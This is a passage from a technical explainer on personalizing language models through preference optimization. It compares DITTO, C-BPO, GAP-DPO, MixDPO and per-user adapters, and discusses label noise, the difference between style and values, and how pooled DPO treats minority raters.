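|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| SFT on the person's emails | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the person's emails in the prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the person wrote | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with no personalization | 27.3% |

Each method took part in 128 comparisons, so DITTO won 88 and SFT won 71. DITTO's lead over prompting is the result least likely to hold today, because current models are much better than GPT-4 at following instructions and examples. Shaikh and colleagues also report that DITTO needs about a tenth as many examples as training on ordinary comparisons does.

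The rejected answers in DITTO teach the model to avoid the stock phrases of AI assistants. GPT-4's emails relied more than DITTO's on phrases such as "hope this message finds you well." Many people, including the email user, would prefer emails without that phrase. If every preferred answer is human and every rejected one comes from a model, the model being trained can lower its DPO loss by learning to sound less like an AI, without learning much about her in particular. Distinguishing these two kinds of learning would require a comparison with a model trained on someone else's emails.

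### Other people's writing as the rejected answer

Using other people's writing as the rejected text removes that shortcut, since people wrote both texts. The model should learn to avoid what sets her colleagues apart from her, such as their jokes or sign-offs. But her colleagues' emails to suppliers, like hers, give an order number and ask for a delivery date. Using those emails as rejected text could teach the model to leave out the order number.

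Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed C-BPO to correct for this overlap in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*. C-BPO uses the same implicit reward $r$ as DPO, but it isn't DPO because the user's texts and the other people's texts answer different prompts. Like BCO, it applies a loss of $-\log \sigma(r - \delta)$ to texts that should become more probable and $-\log \sigma(\delta - r)$ to texts that should become less probable, where $\delta$ is midway between the average rewards of the two groups.

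C-BPO regards other people's writing as a mixture. A fraction $\alpha$ resembles what the user would write, and the rest is truly different. Nobody has labeled which is which, but the user's own texts show what the first part looks like. The method therefore computes the second loss on her texts too, and subtracts it in proportion to $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L} = L^{+}_{\text{user}} + \frac{1}{1 - \alpha}\max\big(0,\; L^{-}_{\text{others}} - \alpha L^{-}_{\text{user}}\big)$$

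Here $L^{+}$ is the average loss for making texts more probable and $L^{-}$ is the average loss for making them less probable. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, and $L^{-}$ is 0.9 on other people's texts and 1.1 on hers, the shared part contributes $0.6 \times 1.1 = 0.66$ of the 0.9. Dividing the remaining 0.24 by $1 - \alpha = 0.4$ gives a loss of 0.6 on the part that differs from her writing.

Ma and colleagues tested this on five tasks, including research abstracts, reviews and news headlines. They scored outputs by ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words an output shares with the text the user wrote. On all five tasks, C-BPO scored higher than SFT with an adapter for each user, while KTO and BCO, which treated other people's texts as simply bad, scored lower. On reviews, for example, C-BPO scored 0.353 and SFT scored 0.319. The gains were largest when the other people's texts came from the users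 whose writing was least like the target user's.

The correction requires the developer to estimate $\alpha$, and when the user has written little, adding more of other people's text makes the results worse. It also requires access to other users' raw writing. A company could reasonably use its employees' published reports this way, but using their private emails would be harder to justify.

### Choosing among candidate pairs

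A developer can pair a user's own writing with any number of model-generated answers, which gives far more possible pairs than training needs. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show how much the selection can matter in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*. They trained Llama-2-7B on data from 50 users with long histories, across four writing tasks: research abstracts, product reviews, news headlines and Amazon book reviews. They used the first 80% of each history for training and the last 10% for testing. The prompts included similar texts from the user's training history.

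The plain DPO baseline used the user's real text as the preferred answer and a sample from the base model as the rejected one. It scored 0.249 on ROUGE-1 for abstracts, while the SFT model it started from scored 0.367. It also did worse than SFT on product reviews and headlines, but better on Amazon book reviews.

| ROUGE-1 | Abstracts | Product reviews | Headlines | Amazon books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
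| SFT, one shared adapter | 0.367 | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
| SFT, one adapter per user | 0.375 | 0.460 | 0.227 | 0.339 |
| DPO, user's text against model text | 0.249 | 0.327 | 0.164 | 0.332 |
| DICE | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.196 | 0.339 |
| GAP-DPO, utility gap only | 0.448 | 0.496 | 0.251 | 0.383 |
| GAP-DPO, utility gap and error gate | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.264 | 0.386 |

The DPO model wrote a long, rambling abstract about "Scene Generalization" and inverted normals for a paper on detecting features in images. DPO had evidently moved the model away from the rejected text but not toward the user's writing.

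This seems to contradict the results for DITTO, which also trains the model to prefer the user's text to its own. The most likely explanation is that DITTO keeps drawing its rejected answers from the current model. If "base model" here means Llama 2 before SFT, the baseline trained the model to avoid text it had already stopped writing. The measures also differ. GPT-4 judged how much DITTO's outputs sounded like the author, while ROUGE-1 heavily penalizes an abstract with the wrong content. Book reviews may have suffered less because much of their wording doesn't depend on technical detail, but the experiment doesn't test this.

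The rejected text matters even when the preferred text stays the same. When Jin and colleagues used other people's reviews as the rejected text instead of the model's text, DPO's score on Amazon books rose from 0.332 to 0.360.

GAP-DPO, the paper's own method, takes both answers in a pair from the SFT model instead of using the user's real text as one of them. The model writes ten candidates for each prompt, and a rule picks one of the 45 possible pairs. The rule uses a utility $q(y)$, which scores how good each candidate is for this user. In the paper, $q(y)$ is the candidate's ROUGE score against what the user really wrote.

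The reasoning behind the rule starts from the DPO update. For a preferred answer $a$ and a rejected answer $b$, one step moves the model's weights in the direction $\beta\,\sigma(-z)(g_a - g_b)$, where $z$ is the margin and $g$ is the gradient of an answer's log-probability. The developer wants the average utility of the model's answers to rise. Its gradient can be estimated from the same two answers as $q_a g_a + q_b g_b$. The dot product of the two directions then predicts how much the step will help. If the gradients of different answers are roughly perpendicular and equally long, this simplifies to

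$$\text{expected gain} \;\propto\; \sigma(-\hat z)\,(q_a - q_b)$$

The difference $q_a - q_b$ is the utility gap. The factor $\sigma(-\hat z)$ is the error gate, where $\hat z$ is an estimate of the margin from an earlier or auxiliary model. DPO gives each pair this same weight during training, so the gate gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

Suppose one pair of candidates has ROUGE scores of 0.50 and 0.20, and the model already ranks it correctly with a margin of 2. The gap is 0.30 and the gate is 0.12, so the product is 0.036. Another pair has scores of 0.45 and 0.30, and the model ranks it wrongly, with a margin of −1. Its gap is 0.15, but its gate is 0.73, so its product is 0.11 and the rule picks it. Similar answers have overlapping gradients, which makes the true gain smaller than the formula predicts.

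With this rule, the score on abstracts rose to 0.448. Choosing by the utility gap alone gave the same result to three decimals, so the gate contributed almost nothing there. It helped noticeably only on headlines. Much of the improvement may come from using the model's own samples on both sides of each pair. DICE, an earlier method that also does this, ranks the samples by implicit reward without using ROUGE, and it reached 0.417.

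The more serious problem is that GAP-DPO is tested on the same measure it uses to select its training pairs, ROUGE against the user's real text. The test texts were new, so no test data leaked into training, but a method that trains for a measure should do well on it. On Amazon books, plain DPO scored higher than GAP-DPO on METEOR, a different measure of word overlap (0.314 against 0.299). Jin and colleagues also had GPT-5 grade five abstracts for their likeness to the originals. GAP-DPO averaged 8.4 out of 10 and shared SFT 6.6, but most of the difference came from one abstract where SFT had missed the topic entirely.

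Word overlap is also a poor measure of a user's taste. An abstract can share many words with the original because the model guessed the paper's subject, and two emails can contain almost the same words although one is much ruder. The table's GAP-DPO scores come from a single model shared by all 50 users. When Jin and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each user, GAP-DPO scored 0.391 on abstracts, only slightly above the 0.375 of per-user SFT. They suggest that each user's data were too few and too noisy to produce a larger gain.

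### Noise in one person's labels

Selecting good comparisons is of limited use if the user's choices are unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many recorded preferences aren't real preferences, because people asked for an opinion will give one even if they don't have one. They cite a person in PRISM who saw the greeting "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and rated this answer 10, 50 and 100.

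The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where a person rated the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart. The differences averaged 35 points and reached 90. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as involving content nobody would have a real preference about, such as greetings. In another 14, the person could reasonably have judged the answer in more than one way. For example, one person gave a noncommittal reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, and may have found it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

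These cases don't imply a noise rate, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for having scores that disagreed. They started with 683 pairs of near-duplicate items rated by the same person, kept the 136 whose scores differed by 15 points or more, and narrowed those to the 44 with identical prompts, answers and models. They don't report how many identical answers got consistent scores. The 136 out of 683, about 20%, isn't the rate for identical answers either, since more than half of the 136 involved prompts or answers that weren't quite the same. An appendix gives a figure of about 55% for a much larger pool, but that pool probably includes different answers to the same prompt, which people should rate differently.

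A second dataset, PluriHarms, can be used to measure how often people are inconsistent, though it contains harm ratings of prompts instead of preferences between answers. It includes three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings for a pair were more than 30 points apart. This is weak evidence about choices between emails, because there were only three pairs and the researchers decided which prompts were equivalent.

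To measure how noisy one user's choices are, the program would have to show her some of the same pairs again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of the items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Meeting both recommendations would take roughly 190 to 400 items, more than most people would willingly judge. With fewer items, the program would have to repeat a larger share of them, or its estimate would be rough.

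If she makes many choices and her mistakes are random, the mistakes mostly weaken the preference DPO learns. Suppose she picks the blunt draft 95% of the time when she is paying attention, but clicks at random one time in five. She then picks it 86% of the time overall. The margin that fits her clicks falls from 2.9 to 1.8, which still favors the blunt draft.

When a user has made few choices, a single mistake has more influence, because DPO gives the most weight to pairs where the model's ranking contradicts the recorded choice. Once the model has learned the user's taste well enough to give typical pairs a margin of 2, a misclick has a margin of −2. Its weight is then 0.88, more than seven times the 0.12 for a correct click.

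### Filtering out inattentive users

Cai and Li try to detect careless clicking without repeating any questions. They have two models of different strength write the two replies. An attentive user should pick the stronger model's reply more often than a user who clicks at random. If attentive people prefer the stronger model with probability $\mu$, and a user's attentiveness is $\eta$ between 0 and 1, then

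$$P(\text{picks the stronger model}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

When $\mu$ is 0.98, a user with an attentiveness of 0.98 picks the stronger model about 48 or 49 times out of 50, and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 does so about 30 times. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across users, then infers each user's level from their choices.

The test used 400 simulated users with 50 pairs each. A reward model supplied the attentive choices, and coin tosses supplied the rest. Keeping only the most attentive 80% of users improved DPO in all four settings, although it discarded a fifth of the data:

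| Prompts | How attentiveness varies | Win rate over the starting model, all users | Most attentive 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Two types of user | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | Continuous | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | Two types of user | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Continuous | 67% | 68% |

When both replies came from the same model, there was no stronger one to look for, and filtering made no difference.

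This approach suits pooled training better than training for one person, because it removes whole users and can't pick out a single user's careless clicks. It also equates attention with agreeing with the majority. Suppose the weaker model writes shorter emails, and the email user carefully picks them 30 times out of 50. The filter would treat her as someone clicking at random and discard her choices. A company that wanted to learn unusual tastes would lose the users it most needed. Cai and Li suggest estimating attentiveness for each choice instead of each user, which would help with careless clicks but wouldn't by itself distinguish them from unusual taste.

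### Five pairs from the email user

Even an accurate click may reveal little. Suppose the email user has made these five choices, all of them carefully:

| Pair | She preferred | She rejected | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | "Our order of 12 May hasn't arrived. When will it?" | "Hello Sam, our order of 12 May hasn't arrived. When will it?" | Informative |
| Refund | "You charged us twice for March. Refund the second payment." | "Could you possibly refund the second of our March payments?" | Informative |
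| Meeting | "Can we meet at 3 instead of 2?" | "Write an email asking to move the meeting to 3." | Trivial |
| Late order | The blunt email of two sentences | The courteous email, with its good wishes and late request | Confounded |
| Invoice | "Dear Ms. Ortiz, I hope you are well. Could you kindly pay invoice 318?" | "Pay invoice 381." | Confounded |

The greeting pair is informative because the drafts differ only in "Hello Sam". The refund pair is informative about tone. Both drafts make the same request in ten words, so her choice can't be due to length.

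The meeting pair is trivial, since anyone would reject a draft that merely repeats her instruction. It still has the same weight as the refund pair at the first training step.

The late-order pair is confounded because its two responses differ in several features at once. DPO can lower the loss by learning any or all of them.

The invoice pair is worse because it teaches the model the opposite of her taste. She wants payment for invoice 318, and the short draft has the wrong number. She picks the long, polite draft because it's correct, but DPO also trains the model on its greeting, good wishes and "kindly".

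Across the five pairs, a model that favored shorter drafts would get three right, tie on the refund pair, and miss the invoice pair. It could seem to have learned her taste without having learned anything about tone. If the program corrected the invoice number before showing her the drafts, she would probably choose the other one. For the late order, the program could remove only the good wishes from the courteous email and ask her to compare the two versions. That would show whether the good wishes bother her, but she would have to answer another question for each of the other differences.

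## Learning style and learning values

The two late-order emails differ only in style, meaning the length, tone, formality and structure of an answer. A person's values are what she believes is right and what she wants weighed when she asks for advice, such as duty to family against ambition. Style shows in almost every answer, because every answer has a length and a tone, but values show only on prompts where people with different values would choose differently. A request for an email about a late order is seldom such a prompt.

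Comparisons therefore carry much more information about style than about values. If one in twenty of the email user's requests raises a question of values, a hundred clicks give a hundred chances to learn her style and five to learn her values. Those five reveal her values only if the two drafts take different positions.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examined UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two widely used preference datasets, and found that the answers in a pair differ mainly in verbosity, tone or writing style rather than in the values they express. It also tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took on topics such as immigration, using GPT-4o to classify each answer as support, neutral or oppose. On the three topics it tabulates, DPO on UltraFeedback changed the probability of any position by at most 0.13. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage before DPO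 had a larger effect, raising one model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 0.38.

DPO did change the model's positions when Bhatia and colleagues built 9,453 prompts, each with one answer for a position and one against. Training the model to prefer support for immigration shifted it 0.53 toward support. Training it to prefer opposition, which was rare in its answers after SFT, only partly moved it toward opposition. A simple explanation is that DPO changes odds. Multiplying the odds by ten raises a position's probability from 50% to 91%, but from 5% to only 34%. Bhatia and colleagues suggest instead that the gradient is stronger for answers the reference model already finds likely, but a pair's weight in the DPO gradient doesn't depend on that. Under either explanation, a user whose values are far from the starting model's may need more training than one who mostly shares them.

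### Eight choices with three explanations

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume she chose Brown for its small classes rather than because it comes first in the alphabet. The Bradley-Terry model has no built-in assumptions about which differences between two options are likely to explain a choice.

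Suppose the email user asks eight policy questions, such as whether the city should cap rents, make buses free or build public housing, and gets two drafts for each. One draft is always short, unhedged and in favor of government action. On rents, it reads, "Yes. Tenants will benefit from steadier rents." The other is always long, hedged and opposed. On rents, it reads, "It's a difficult question and the evidence is mixed, but a cap might discourage builders, so on balance the city should probably leave rents alone." She picks the short draft all eight times.

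She may prefer short answers, dislike hedging, or share the political view. Each explanation predicts all eight choices. To see what this does to the loss, give every answer a score of $w_s s + w_h h + w_v v$, where $s$, $h$ and $v$ are 1 if the answer is short, unhedged and in favor, and 0 otherwise. The preferred draft has three ones and the rejected draft three zeros, so in every pair

$$\text{margin} = w_s + w_h + w_v$$

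Weights of (3, 0, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (1, 1, 1) all give a margin of 3 and a loss of 0.049, so eighty more pairs like these would not distinguish between them.

What the model learns then depends on how training changes it. In this small example, gradient descent from zero raises the three weights equally. If one feature had a value of 2 instead of 1, its weight would grow twice as fast and it would contribute four times as much to the margin. In a language model, the features that training can change most easily have a similar advantage. Length and hedging are plausibly among them, but the eight pairs don't guarantee that. A user who only wanted brevity could end up with a model that argues for government action.

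Three further comparisons change one feature at a time:

| What differs | Draft A | Draft B | Who has a reason to pick A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | "Yes. Tenants will benefit from steadier rents." | "Yes. Tenants will benefit from steadier rents, since they will know a year ahead what they have to pay." | Someone who prefers short answers |
| Hedging | "Yes. Tenants will benefit from steadier rents." | "Maybe. Tenants might benefit from steadier rents." | Someone who dislikes hedging |
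| Political view | "Yes. Tenants will benefit from steadier rents." | "No. Builders will respond with fewer homes." | Someone who shares the view |

The length pair doesn't perfectly isolate length, because the longer draft also adds a reason. One click on each pair isn't enough, either. If she cares only about the policy, she has no reason to prefer either draft in the length and hedging pairs but still has to pick one, so a quarter of the time she picks both the short draft and the unhedged one by chance. With five versions of the length pair, the chance that she picks the short draft every time by luck is only 1 in 32. Five versions of all three pairs would mean fifteen new comparisons to interpret the original eight.

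Two comparisons would be enough if exactly one explanation were true and the user chose consistently. The program could first show a short, hedged draft opposing rent caps and a long, plain one supporting them, then a long, plain draft opposing them and a short, hedged one supporting them. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of clicks. But most people have more than one preference, so the two clicks could mislead.

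Real features rarely match as perfectly as in the eight pairs, but a strong correlation is enough to cause problems. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, labeled UltraFeedback pairs with a formula that weighted instruction following at three quarters and truthfulness at one quarter. They then trained reward models on data in which the two qualities were correlated to different degrees.

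| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar new pairs | Accuracy when the correlation is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only on similar pairs would see a loss of less than two points and miss most of the damage. The experiment didn't include DPO, but DPO fits the same formula with an implicit reward, so it should have the same weakness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend controlled comparisons over whatever pairs come up in use.

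A system can also ask the user why she made a choice. In a trial by Wojtowicz and colleagues, people made 20 choices, and after each one some of them saw three inferred reasons for it, which they could affirm or remove. A simple preference model then predicted their other choices. This feedback improved the model's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points on moral dilemmas. It made no reliable difference on movies, yet participants still preferred the profile that used their corrections. So a user's agreement with a description of her taste is weak evidence that the description predicts her choices.

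### Training on inferred values

*GRAVITY* (Dey, Rosa and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to personalize book descriptions for 400 Amazon customers in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan. GPT-4o wrote short scenarios that illustrated or contradicted each of 150 statements about values, such as the importance of leisure. It also read each person's reviews and predicted whether they would support, oppose or be neutral toward each statement. If it predicted support, the scenario illustrating the statement became the preferred answer. With similar pairs for interests and personality, each person had about 1,000 pairs, none of which they had labeled themselves. A single Llama model learned from everyone's pairs, with each person's profile in the prompt.

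GPT-4o was also the judge. It played each customer, working from a summary of their reviews, and compared the new descriptions with the originals.

| Method | Preferred to the original description |
|---|---|
| Prompt to make the description more engaging, no personal data | 63.5% |
| SFT on the GRAVITY data | 72.6% |
| Prompt with the person's most relevant reviews | 75.5% |
| DPO using only age, gender and country | 79.0% |
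| DPO on the GRAVITY data | 82.7% |

DPO beat SFT by ten points, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the SFT version was trained to complete statements about what the person would do, with a learning rate five times as high.

Comparing GRAVITY with DPO on demographics alone is more informative. The demographics-only model was trained to prefer descriptions that GPT-4o had written to be engaging over deliberately less engaging ones, with no data on anyone's values. GRAVITY's much richer data added less than four points, and the judge rated the demographics-only model's descriptions as slightly more interesting, at 4.24 out of 5 against 4.10. Most of the improvement over the original could therefore come from livelier writing.

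Dey and colleagues found that removing the pairs about values lowered performance by 8.9 points. But this also removed up to 450 of each person's roughly 1,000 pairs, so the model had much less to train on. A better control would have replaced those pairs with the same number reflecting someone else's values.

GRAVITY also reports a study in which 120 people ranked three descriptions of each of ten books. Participants preferred GRAVITY's version to the original 86.7% of the time, and a version from a series of prompts 78.9% of the time. Some of their comments point to values. For example, a Brazilian supporter of women's rights picked out a passage about a heroine taking control of her own body. But the study didn't include an SFT version or a DPO version without values, so it can't show which part of the method people liked.

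### Training on stated values

Multiple-choice questions remove much of the influence of style, because the model picks an answer instead of writing one. In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write everyday dilemmas that set risk-taking against caution, competition against collaboration, immediate against delayed reward, or intuition against analysis. The prompt states which side the user prefers, and the model has to pick an option that fits.

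Their method, Preference-Paired Fine-Tuning (PFT), trains on each dilemma twice, once for each side:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_+\, \ell(x, p^+, y^+) + \lambda_-\, \ell(x, p^-, y^-)$$

Here $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the opposing preferences, $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the answers that fit them, and $\ell$ is the ordinary SFT loss. There is no rejected answer. Because the dilemma is the same both times, the model can do well only by using the stated preference.

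| Average accuracy for the two sides | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 55.9% | 66.0% | 51.9% |
| DPO on the $p^+$ side only | 60.1% | 67.5% | 78.5% |
| DPO on both sides | 75.9% | 73.3% | 87.0% |
| PFT | 85.1% | 75.0% | 88.9% |

PFT beat DPO by nine points on the smallest model and by less than two on the others. Training on both sides mattered more than the choice between PFT and DPO. When the smallest model learned only the $p^-$ side through DPO, its accuracy for the opposite preference dropped from 48.3% to 27.5%. This could be a problem for an adapter trained on one person's choices. If most of those choices are cautious decisions about savings, the adapter may also become cautious about that person's career, where they would rather take risks. Wang and colleagues designed PFT partly because preferences change with the situation.

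The paper's headline accuracy of 96.67% comes from another dataset, on which plain SFT on both sides scored the same. The "preferences" in that dataset include a tendency to make things up, which few people would consider a value.

The dilemmas are better evidence than GRAVITY's book descriptions that training can affect how a model applies values. But they test whether the model follows a value stated in the prompt, and the email user's clicks don't include a stated value. The paper also tries to infer preferences from three past examples, again without real users.

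### Modeling the strength of a preference

People also hold some preferences more strongly than others, which ordinary DPO ignores. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, replace the fixed beta with a distribution of possible values:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim p(\beta)}\, \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Training adjusts the distribution of beta along with the policy. Using a distribution instead of a fixed beta mostly affects pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. Suppose the difference between the log-ratios is −30. With beta fixed at 0.1, the gradient with respect to that difference has a size of 0.095. If beta is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, its average is still 0.1, but the gradient shrinks to 0.015. In effect, MixDPO treats a choice that contradicts the other choices as probably a weak preference.

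The tests used pooled data, including PRISM, and GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of the SFT model it started from. With Pythia-2.8B on PRISM, DPO won 51.1% of comparisons and the better version of MixDPO, which uses a gamma distribution, won 62.3%. With Llama-3.2-1B, the improvement was only three points. On Anthropic's HH dataset, the gamma version did much worse than DPO, winning 58.2% of comparisons with Pythia, while DPO won 69.3%. This is a problem for the method, because its distribution is supposed to narrow toward a single beta when preferences are fairly uniform.

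The gain with Pythia on PRISM remained at 11 points after a correction for length, so longer answers don't explain it. But the judge had no information about PRISM's raters, so it couldn't tell whether an answer suited their values. Imai and colleagues say that MixDPO models how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, but not their disagreements about what quality is. MixDPO could reduce the influence of the email user's careless clicks, but it can't represent the difference between her and someone who wants the opposite.

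### Whether a model judge can tell

A reader may prefer a book description that mentions friendship because it is livelier than the alternative or because they value friendship. A judge that only reports which description is more engaging gives the same verdict in both cases. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) identifies a bias toward style as a failure mode of model judges. Wang and colleagues had people check GPT's scores for written answers. The checkers accepted 83% of the scores as reasonable, but noticed slightly high scores for fluent answers that only partly fit the stated preference.

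Model judges do better with a narrower question. When Bhatia and colleagues had GPT-4o classify answers as for, against or neutral on a topic, its labels matched their own in 92 of 100 cases. Recognizing support for immigration is easier than recognizing advice that suits a particular person, but the result suggests asking judges about an answer's position separately from its quality.

The experiments could also have been designed to separate style from values. In GRAVITY, the judge could have played one customer while reading descriptions written for another. If those descriptions had beaten the original as often as the ones written for the right customer, the personal data would have added nothing. For advice, another model could first rewrite every answer to the same length and tone, so that the answers differed mainly in the position they took. Without such controls, the results for GRAVITY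 and MixDPO are at least as consistent with better writing in general as with a better match to people's values.

### How far to follow a user's values

Suppose the email user, who puts family first, is deciding whether to turn down the promotion to stay near her ailing parent. A model that adopts her values would advise her to stay, while one that respects them only in tone and emphasis would discuss what each choice means for her parent, then for her career, and leave the decision to her.

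Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) give some support to the first approach in *Personalisation within bounds*. They argue that people may legitimately disagree about values and ideologies as well as conversational style, and that learning from individuals could align models better with each of them. Refusing to personalize doesn't make a model neutral. Bhatia and colleagues found that 67% of the relevant answers they sampled from Alpaca, a popular SFT dataset, supported the position in question, and that models trained on it picked up the tendency. If the email user's values don't influence the model, the values in its training data still shape the advice she gets.

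However, *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) warns that personalized content can create echo chambers and divide public debate. Wang and colleagues worry about reinforcing harmful or extreme preferences, and excluded sensitive and identity-related traits from their dilemmas. For example, one of GRAVITY's 150 statements, taken from the World Values Survey, is that men make better political leaders than women. If GPT-4o guesses from someone's book reviews that they agree, DPO trains the model to prefer a scenario in which a student argues for this view. That may do little harm when the model writes a book description, but it could do a lot when the model answers a question about whom to vote for.

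Kirk and colleagues propose a three-tier policy in which users can personalize a model within limits set by organizations and by national or international authorities. A company or government could then rule out the scenario about political leaders. The policy wouldn't settle what to do about the promotion, because valuing duty to family is well within any reasonable limit.

There is a good case for letting values inferred from clicks affect only what the model emphasizes. She will notice if training wrongly makes her emails short, and can object. But if it wrongly makes the model put family first, the advice to stay will look like ordinary advice, and she may never learn that it rests on a mistake. Such mistakes are common. In GRAVITY's user study, GPT-4o had ten of each participant's own answers to work from, and participants still rejected about one in six of its guesses about their other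 values.

Values she has written down herself are different, because she can read and correct them. On a decision that mainly concerns her own life, the model could reasonably base its recommendation on them. It should still tell her if the new job would pay for better care for her parent.

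## Storing a user's preferences: separate weights, user embeddings and examples in the prompt

If the email user has written down her values, the software can put them straight into the prompt. Her clicks are harder to use because the software has to turn them into something it can store for her and apply to her next request. Pooled training skips this step, which hurts users with unusual tastes the most.

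### What pooled DPO does to a minority

Suppose ten raters compare the same two summaries of a Reddit post. Seven always prefer the long one and three always prefer the short one. If $m$ is the margin of the long summary over the short one, the ten choices add up to a loss of

$$-7\log\sigma(m) - 3\log\sigma(-m)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $7\,\sigma(-m) = 3\,\sigma(m)$, so $\sigma(m) = 0.7$. DPO has learned the vote share, a 70% chance of choosing the long summary, which matches none of the ten raters. The model is off by 0.3 for the seven raters who always choose the long summary and by 0.7 for the three who never do.

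Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove both points in general in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. When two groups disagree, the error for each group is proportional to the size of the other, so a smaller minority has a larger error. If nine raters disagreed with one, the error for that one would be 0.9.

Li and colleagues call this majority voting. "Averaging" would describe the learned preference more accurately, since a prediction of 70% still reflects some disagreement. But the policy can come close to majority rule. A 70% prediction requires a margin of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. With beta at 0.1, the log-ratios must differ by 8.5, which multiplies the odds of the long summary by about 4,800. If the reference model wrote the two summaries equally often, the trained policy would write the long one 99.98% of the time. With beta at 1, it would write the long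 one 70% of the time.

The proof covers pairs that several people have judged, which are rare in practice. But a network applies what it learns from one pair to similar ones, so it also averages preferences across different pairs. Li and colleagues trained a model on simulated raters with this seven-to-three split. Pooled DPO predicted 75% of the majority's choices on new pairs and 25% of the minority's.

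Pooled training can still adapt to users a little, because different people ask for different things. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a pooled model can learn the preferences that go with certain kinds of prompt. If most people who ask about code like terse answers, the model can learn to answer coding questions tersely. This doesn't help the email user, whose colleagues write to the same suppliers about the same late orders but like a warmer tone.

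To serve both her and her colleagues, the model needs some information about which of them is asking. Developers have supplied it as extra weights, extra vectors or extra text:

| Design | What training changes | What the software stores per user | What a new user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapter | That user's adapter | About 8 MB of weights | The ordinary model, until she has pairs to train on |
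| User embedding | A shared model and all the embeddings | From 20 bytes to 82 KB | A generic embedding |
| Examples in the prompt | A shared model | A handful of her pairs | Personal answers after a few choices |
| Written summary | A shared summarizer, and sometimes the model too | Roughly 50 to 320 tokens of text | Personal answers after a few choices |

### A separate adapter for each user

Separate adapters require no change to the DPO loss. The developer trains the email user's adapter only on her preference pairs, so her colleagues' choices can't override hers.

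The storage is easy to work out. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) examine adapters of 4.19 million weights for Llama-2-7B. That is 64 times the 65,536 weights in the earlier LoRA example, which would fit two adapted matrices in each of the model's 32 layers. At two bytes per weight, this gives:

| Users | Storage for adapters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 MB |
| 1,024 | 8.6 GB |
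| 1,000,000 | 8.4 TB |

A full copy of the model at the same precision takes about 13.5 GB, more than the adapters for a thousand users combined. Sui and colleagues trained these adapters on texts and labels from users' histories, without preference comparisons, but the choice of training loss doesn't affect an adapter's size.

Some papers argue that storing separate weights for each user scales poorly. *SPRInG* (2026), whose adapters take about 6.2 MB each, considers that size practical at scale. *SPRInG* is more convincing on storage alone, since adapters for a million users would fit on one large hard drive. Training a million adapters is harder, and so is loading the right one into GPU memory for each request.

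A more basic weakness is that an adapter trained on one person contains nothing learned from anyone else. A new adapter has no effect on the model, so a new user gets ordinary answers until she has made enough choices. Her clicks then have to teach it things that thousands of other users' clicks could have taught it already. (With so many weights and so few pairs, it can also overfit.)

Sui and colleagues measured how much the adapters of different users have in common. They found the 32 directions, out of roughly 4,000, that best describe the changes one group of users' adapters make to the model. These 32 accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes made by other users' adapters, measured by squared size. Random directions accounted for 0.8%, so much of what each adapter learns separately is the same.

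LINEUP trains a shared bank of 32 adapter components. For each request, it chooses four of them based on the user's history and the request, then combines them. It fits only eight weights to each user, which take up 16 bytes. For 1,024 users, the whole system needs 151 MB.

| Method | Accuracy at predicting a user's movie tags |
|---|---|
| No personalization | 47.0% |
| Separate adapters | 61.9% |
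| LINEUP with randomly chosen components | 49.7% |
| LINEUP without the eight numbers | 63.4% |
| LINEUP | 64.5% |

The user's history matters, because choosing the components at random removes most of the benefit. Nearly all of the history's benefit comes from using it to select shared components, and the eight personal numbers add only about one point. With a single record of a user's past behavior, LINEUP was slightly more accurate than a separate adapter at sorting news articles, at 80.6% against 79.3%.

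The result may not carry over to DPO, because movie tags have right answers, unlike tone in emails. But it fits Jin and colleagues' finding that GAP-DPO scored higher on research abstracts when 50 users shared one model than when each had their own adapter.

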